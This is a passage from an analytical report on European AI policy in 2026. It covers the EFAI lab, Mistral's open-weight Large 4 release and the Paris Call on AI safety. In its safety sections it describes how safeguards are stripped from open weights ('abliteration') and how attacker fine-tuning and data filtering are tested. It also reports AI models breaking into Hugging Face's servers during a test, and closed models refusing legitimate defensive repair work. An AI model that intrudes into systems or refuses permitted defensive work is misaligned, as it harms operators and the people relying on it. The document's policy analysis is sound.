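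On 22 September, around the time of the UN General Assembly, Macron called for an alternative AI model to avoid depending on the United States and China, according to *Macron pede um modelo alternativo de IA* (2026), an AFP report in Estado de Minas. "Model" here can mean a general approach as well as a piece of software. He had used the word in the broader sense in Delhi, when he said that Europe and India needed "our own balanced model".

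### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted the Tech Creators Summit at the Élysée. Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) names the eight companies it was built around: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. They promised to speed up their work on AI together, and their projects may yield up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). (The Élysée also issued a "Paris call" on industrial competitiveness that day, which is separate from November's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.)

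Governments used the summit to launch the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI, a non-profit research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission. It is meant for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) sets out the resources:

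- More than €1 billion to start the laboratory.
- An initial €800 million over five years from private partners, including Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip company.
- Access to public computers amounting to 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, which the participating countries are "planning" to provide. A GPU is the type of chip that developers use to train models.

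One hundred million hours equals about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. That would cover the final training of DeepSeek's V3 roughly 35 times, although V3 was two years old by then. The private pledge of money is more modest, at €160 million a year, while Mistral alone has put its capital spending for a single year at around a billion.

The project is also late. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The laboratory should now start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The governments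 still have to set up the legal consortium they want to use for it, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approvals.

The founders call EFAI "open" and say its breakthroughs will be "based on open science". Neither phrase commits it to publishing model weights. Open science usually means sharing papers, methods and often data, so the laboratory could publish all its papers without releasing its models. By contrast, OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build language models, promises to open its data, documentation, training code and evaluation metrics.

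EFAI's founders also have a reason to hold some weights back. They want it to produce new European start-ups, and investors will ask what those start-ups have that competitors cannot download. But governments are offering public computers, so taxpayers could fairly expect to use the results, and a published paper without the weights would not be much help to a hospital worried about a repeat of June. The founders can still settle this in the laboratory's rules.

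### Who profits from published weights

Macron presents open models as good for Europe's users and its industry. The benefit to users is fairly clear after Fable, but the benefit to industry is harder to show, because a developer that publishes its weights also gives them to its rivals. Olivier Ezratty made this objection about open data in 2018.

If Mistral publishes a model under a licence that allows any use, a rival American cloud company can install it and charge European customers to run it without paying Mistral. Institut de l'Entreprise (2026), a French business think tank, reports that 80 per cent of European spending on software and cloud services benefits American companies. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2025, although their sales rose because the market grew about sixfold over roughly the same period. A free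 French model running on American servers would do little to reverse that loss of market share. Alice Pannier (2022) had already warned that the private interests of the largest technology companies were increasingly shaping ordinary open-source software.

American developers, however, have stronger models of their own, so they learn less from a published Mistral model than a small firm in Lyon does. Openness also attracts buyers. The same think tank reports that 63 per cent of organisations in Europe choose open source to reduce their dependence on a single supplier. That figure comes from Perforce, which sells support for open-source software, and it does not show that these organisations would pay for a European AI model. Still, the Fable episode can only have made them more receptive to one.

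Mistral still gives some models away, but it sells access to others and, increasingly, computing power. In Delhi Macron cited its new data centre investment in Sweden and its purchase of Koyeb, a cloud start-up, as steps towards a European AI cloud. Selling computing power makes sense for a company that publishes weights, because a customer who gets the model for free still needs machines to run it on. But that customer can rent the machines from anybody, and a "buy European" policy would encourage them to choose a European provider.

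The two slogans are compatible when Macron lets the whole world use what Europeans make and asks Europeans to buy European. They conflict when a ministry has to choose between a closed European model and an open-weight foreign one. Washington doesn't directly control the European supplier, but the ministry would still depend on that supplier, whereas it could keep the foreign weights permanently. If the aim is to avoid being cut off, the ministry should give getting a copy of the weights priority over where the supplier is based.

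A European preference could also leave buyers with very few suppliers. Stanciuc reports that critics in other EU countries consider one national champion a weak basis for a continent's independence. The champion is not fully independent either. European AI firms still rely on American cloud services, chips and models, according to *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*, a Reuters report reposted by climateerinvest (2026). In another paper, the French AI and Digital Council calls absolute sovereignty an illusion and treats open source as one way to reduce dependence, alongside pooled demand and cooperation between the state and companies.

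Macron wants independence from Chinese models as well as American ones, but the Chinese case is awkward because Chinese developers have published strong models that European institutions can download and keep. He conceded in Delhi that Europe lagged behind China, so a hospital that compares only price, performance and the risk of interruption may well choose a Chinese model. It could still have reasons not to. The developer may have trained the model to avoid certain subjects and may never publish a future version, and engineers cannot easily check weights for hidden flaws. European taxpayers may also want Europe to keep the skills needed to build such models. These are respectable arguments for paying more for a European model, but Macron has to make them separately from the argument about interruption, because a downloaded Chinese model would also have kept working on 13 June.

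## Open weights and public safety, autumn 2026

A model that nobody can switch off is as useful to a criminal as to a hospital. When Macron called for open models in June, after the Fable order, his quoted remarks covered only the benefits. The risks became harder to ignore in October 2026, when Mistral published the weights of a model that it advertised as one of the best in the world at finding security flaws.

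### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October. The model has about one trillion weights, or parameters, and uses 49 billion of them for each token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step. Customers could try it on Mistral's servers immediately, but the company withheld the weights until the end of the month so that cybersecurity firms, "vetted partners" and state authorities could first red-team a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Even this three-week delay was something of a concession from Arthur Mensch, who had said in 2024 that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models.

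On 8 October, before the results were available, Macron told an event run by Bpifrance, the state investment bank, that Mistral had joined the race to build frontier models, and that only months earlier he had heard many people doubt the company. He named the United States and China as the other contenders, with Canada and France in between, according to the Chinese portal Sina's *马克龙称看好自家AI发展，“在中美之间还有法国”* (2026). His quoted remarks would have applied equally well to a closed model, and Mistral's Large 4 was still closed that day.

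Macron also overstated the rank of Mistral's Large 4. It scored 41 per cent on a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Large 4 is probably the strongest open-weight model from outside China.

Mistral released the weights on 29 October, but the public learned little about what the testers had found. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that the company described the testers only as governments and enterprises, and said they had asked for more control over how long the model thinks. According to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), the release itself revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws.

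Mistral reported that its model, as released, refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious requests on the cyber-related prompts of three test sets, against 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and that none of the refusal figures measures that. The state authorities may have come closer to measuring it, since they had the less restricted version. The public would learn more from their findings than from the refusal rate.

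### How much training went into it

The AI Act's relief for open models normally ends at 10^25 training operations. Engineers estimate training at six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For Large 4 that gives 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion operations per token. Dividing 10^25 by this figure gives about 34 trillion tokens. (Mistral's count of active parameters rises to 52 billion if it includes the layers that convert text into numbers and back, which would lower the answer to 32 trillion.)

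Mistral's specifications give the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens or the total computation, so they do not show whether Large 4 crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations, though it could easily have done so. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, which would need roughly a month to reach the threshold at 40 per cent of their rated speed. At the daily rate that Sina reports, the three weeks of extra training between the preview and the release would have added only about 1 per cent of the threshold.

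Large 4's licence lets anyone download, modify and use the model commercially, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral, according to Maier. This stops an American cloud company from selling access to the model without paying Mistral, a risk that was the main commercial objection to giving weights away. The restriction may also disqualify Large 4 from the AI Act's open-source relief, even if the model is below the threshold, because the relief requires a licence that allows free use and redistribution.

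### Can safeguards survive publication?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes three problems with open weights. Developers cannot recall the weights after release, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and people can run the model where nobody is monitoring it. The report also acknowledges large benefits for research and for users with little money.

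Maier reports that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in its live traffic and is adjusting the model's guardrails in response. People who run downloaded copies do not appear in that traffic and will not receive the adjustment.

Altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests has become common enough to have a name, "abliteration". *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a *CTC Sentinel* study of terrorist misuse, treats it as a problem specific to open-weight models. A developer therefore needs to know what its model could do after someone has removed the refusals and trained it further.

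Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang et al., 2025) describes how researchers trained gpt-oss, whose larger version has 117 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used hacking competitions. The resulting models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, they increased biological capabilities at most slightly.

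OpenAI was judging its own product, and its conclusion is outdated because it rested on a comparison with models from the first half of 2025. By October 2026, according to Nolan, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated even the preview of Large 4 about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. But the method is still good, and Mistral could apply it to Large 4 and publish the result.

A more ambitious approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after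 training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

This is the best evidence that a model can have both open weights and lasting safeguards, at least in biology. But Large 4 is about 150 times bigger than the models in the experiment, and nobody has shown that the result holds at that size. Cybersecurity is also a less promising field for filtering, because a model that can repair a flaw in a program must be able to recognise one, and Mistral markets Large 4 for that skill. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's account of its filtering. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on the pretraining data for Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3.

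### Who gains from the release

Defenders of open weights often reply that one more release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already do with existing models. This is probably true of Large 4. On Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair security flaws, Large 4 scores 51 per cent and two Chinese open-weight models score 56 and 57. Judging by this index, an attacker would have lost little if Mistral had withheld the weights. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". If he were right, the release would have given attackers something new, but the index contradicts his claim about cyber.

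Every developer can use this argument to justify releasing a model slightly better than its competitors', so the total risk keeps growing even though no single release adds much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore say at what point it would stop releasing more capable models, even if a competitor had already released one nearly as capable.

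Critics sometimes underestimate the case for using open-weight models defensively. In July 2026, models controlled by OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. The staff then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and it helped them deal with the damage.

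Mistral makes a similar point with test scores. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing and repairing real flaws because they refuse the tasks. A closed developer could fix this by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less, as Mistral did with vetted partners in October. A large bank would probably qualify, but a small hospital might not. The developer or its government could also withdraw access at any time.

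Open weights also allow outside scrutiny, though less of it depends on publication than people tend to claim. Artificial Analysis can measure a model's performance through the developer's service, but researchers need the weights to study how the model works inside or what further training can turn it into. *Deep Ignorance* required full control over the models, and an outside group would need Large 4's weights to check how well its refusals hold up.

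The Centre for Future Generations takes a middle position in *Beyond the binary*. It favours openness in advanced AI where people can manage the risks, and supports public investment in the ability to monitor and respond to misuse. This seems right to me as a principle, but it leaves others to decide which models are too risky, which is the hard part.

 

### The "marketing of fear"

Mensch distrusts many of the people who want to make that decision. In June 2026 he accused his American rivals of a "marketing of fear" that would entrench monopolies, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). He saw OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for regulation as simply an attempt to stop competitors from catching up.

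Macron has a point about incentives. Strict rules cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would not restrict companies that keep theirs private. Governments should be wary when a company proposes rules that its competitors would find hardest to follow.

But a warning can be correct even if it is self-serving. Mensch has a commercial interest too, since Mistral attracts customers by publishing weights. Bengio and his co-authors describe the same risks and do not sell a rival model. The break-in at Hugging Face was real and hurt a company friendly to open models. Fear also turned out to be poor marketing for Anthropic, since the American government issued the Fable order two days after franceinfo published Mensch's remarks. In November Mistral itself signed a declaration that lists loss of control among the risks of frontier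 models.

### The Paris Call

That declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting that Macron hosted on 9 November, partly by video. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presents it as a sequel to the G7 meeting in Évian on 17 June, where heads of government had met the leaders of AI laboratories. The signatories made three main commitments:

- **Evaluation.** They will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format.
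- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build mechanisms for shutting models down.
- **Warning.** Governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

Six states initially signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list remained open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but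 left out Sakana AI.

The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. No Chinese developer appears on either list, so the companies behind the strongest open-weight models have made no commitment under the call.

The signatories dealt with open models in a single clause. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by abliteration, and the importance of addressing it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". In the same passage they "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but acknowledging the risk does not require an open developer to test how easily its safeguards can be removed or to delay a release.

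The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developers' control. Anthropic can keep it by stopping its servers. Mistral can halt a training run, close its own service and ask Hugging Face to take down the files, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working. A shutdown switch built into the model would not help much, since users can run the weights with software that ignores it.

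Cloud companies could do more. Even a compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's large data-centre chips, according to Stanciuc, so many users will rent machines. The owner of a machine can stop a customer's program, but would have to know what the customer was running, and organisations with their own hardware would not be affected. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a selling point, and after June many customers will agree with him. It also means that a developer's last real chance to stop an open model is before publication.

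The signatories did not agree on any test result that should prevent a release, and the declaration contains no shared risk limits or penalties. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and these omissions support the complaint. In his post that day, Macron stressed that he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, alerts and developers' responsibility.

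A defender of the Call could add that the signatories also promised to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, that the AI Act already gives European regulators binding rules to enforce, and that common tests would make it easier to agree on limits later. This is a fair defence of the Call as a first step, but it depends on governments agreeing on those limits, and the Call sets no date for that.

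### Testing AI like toys

In a mid-November video, Macron compared testing AI to testing toys, according to the headline of Berezhnaya (2026), *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*. He also praised Mistral as one of the world's few developers of frontier models and warned that humans could lose control of AI.

The comparison with toys works well for testing before release. European law requires manufacturers to assess a toy's safety before they sell it, and testers pull at a teddy bear's eyes because children will. The equivalent test for an open-weight model is to try to remove its safeguards and see what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A refusal rate measured on the unmodified model doesn't show this. The comparison no longer holds after release, because Mistral cannot recall Large 4 the way a manufacturer can recall a dangerous toy.

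Macron's tone had changed considerably since February 2025, when his summit envoy said there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. He still supported Mistral, and the Call he sponsored expressly protects the benefits of open weights. He had added conditions to his position, including independent testing, incident reporting and accountable developers, but these apply to frontier models in general. In his quoted remarks, he did not say what test result would lead a French developer to keep its weights private.
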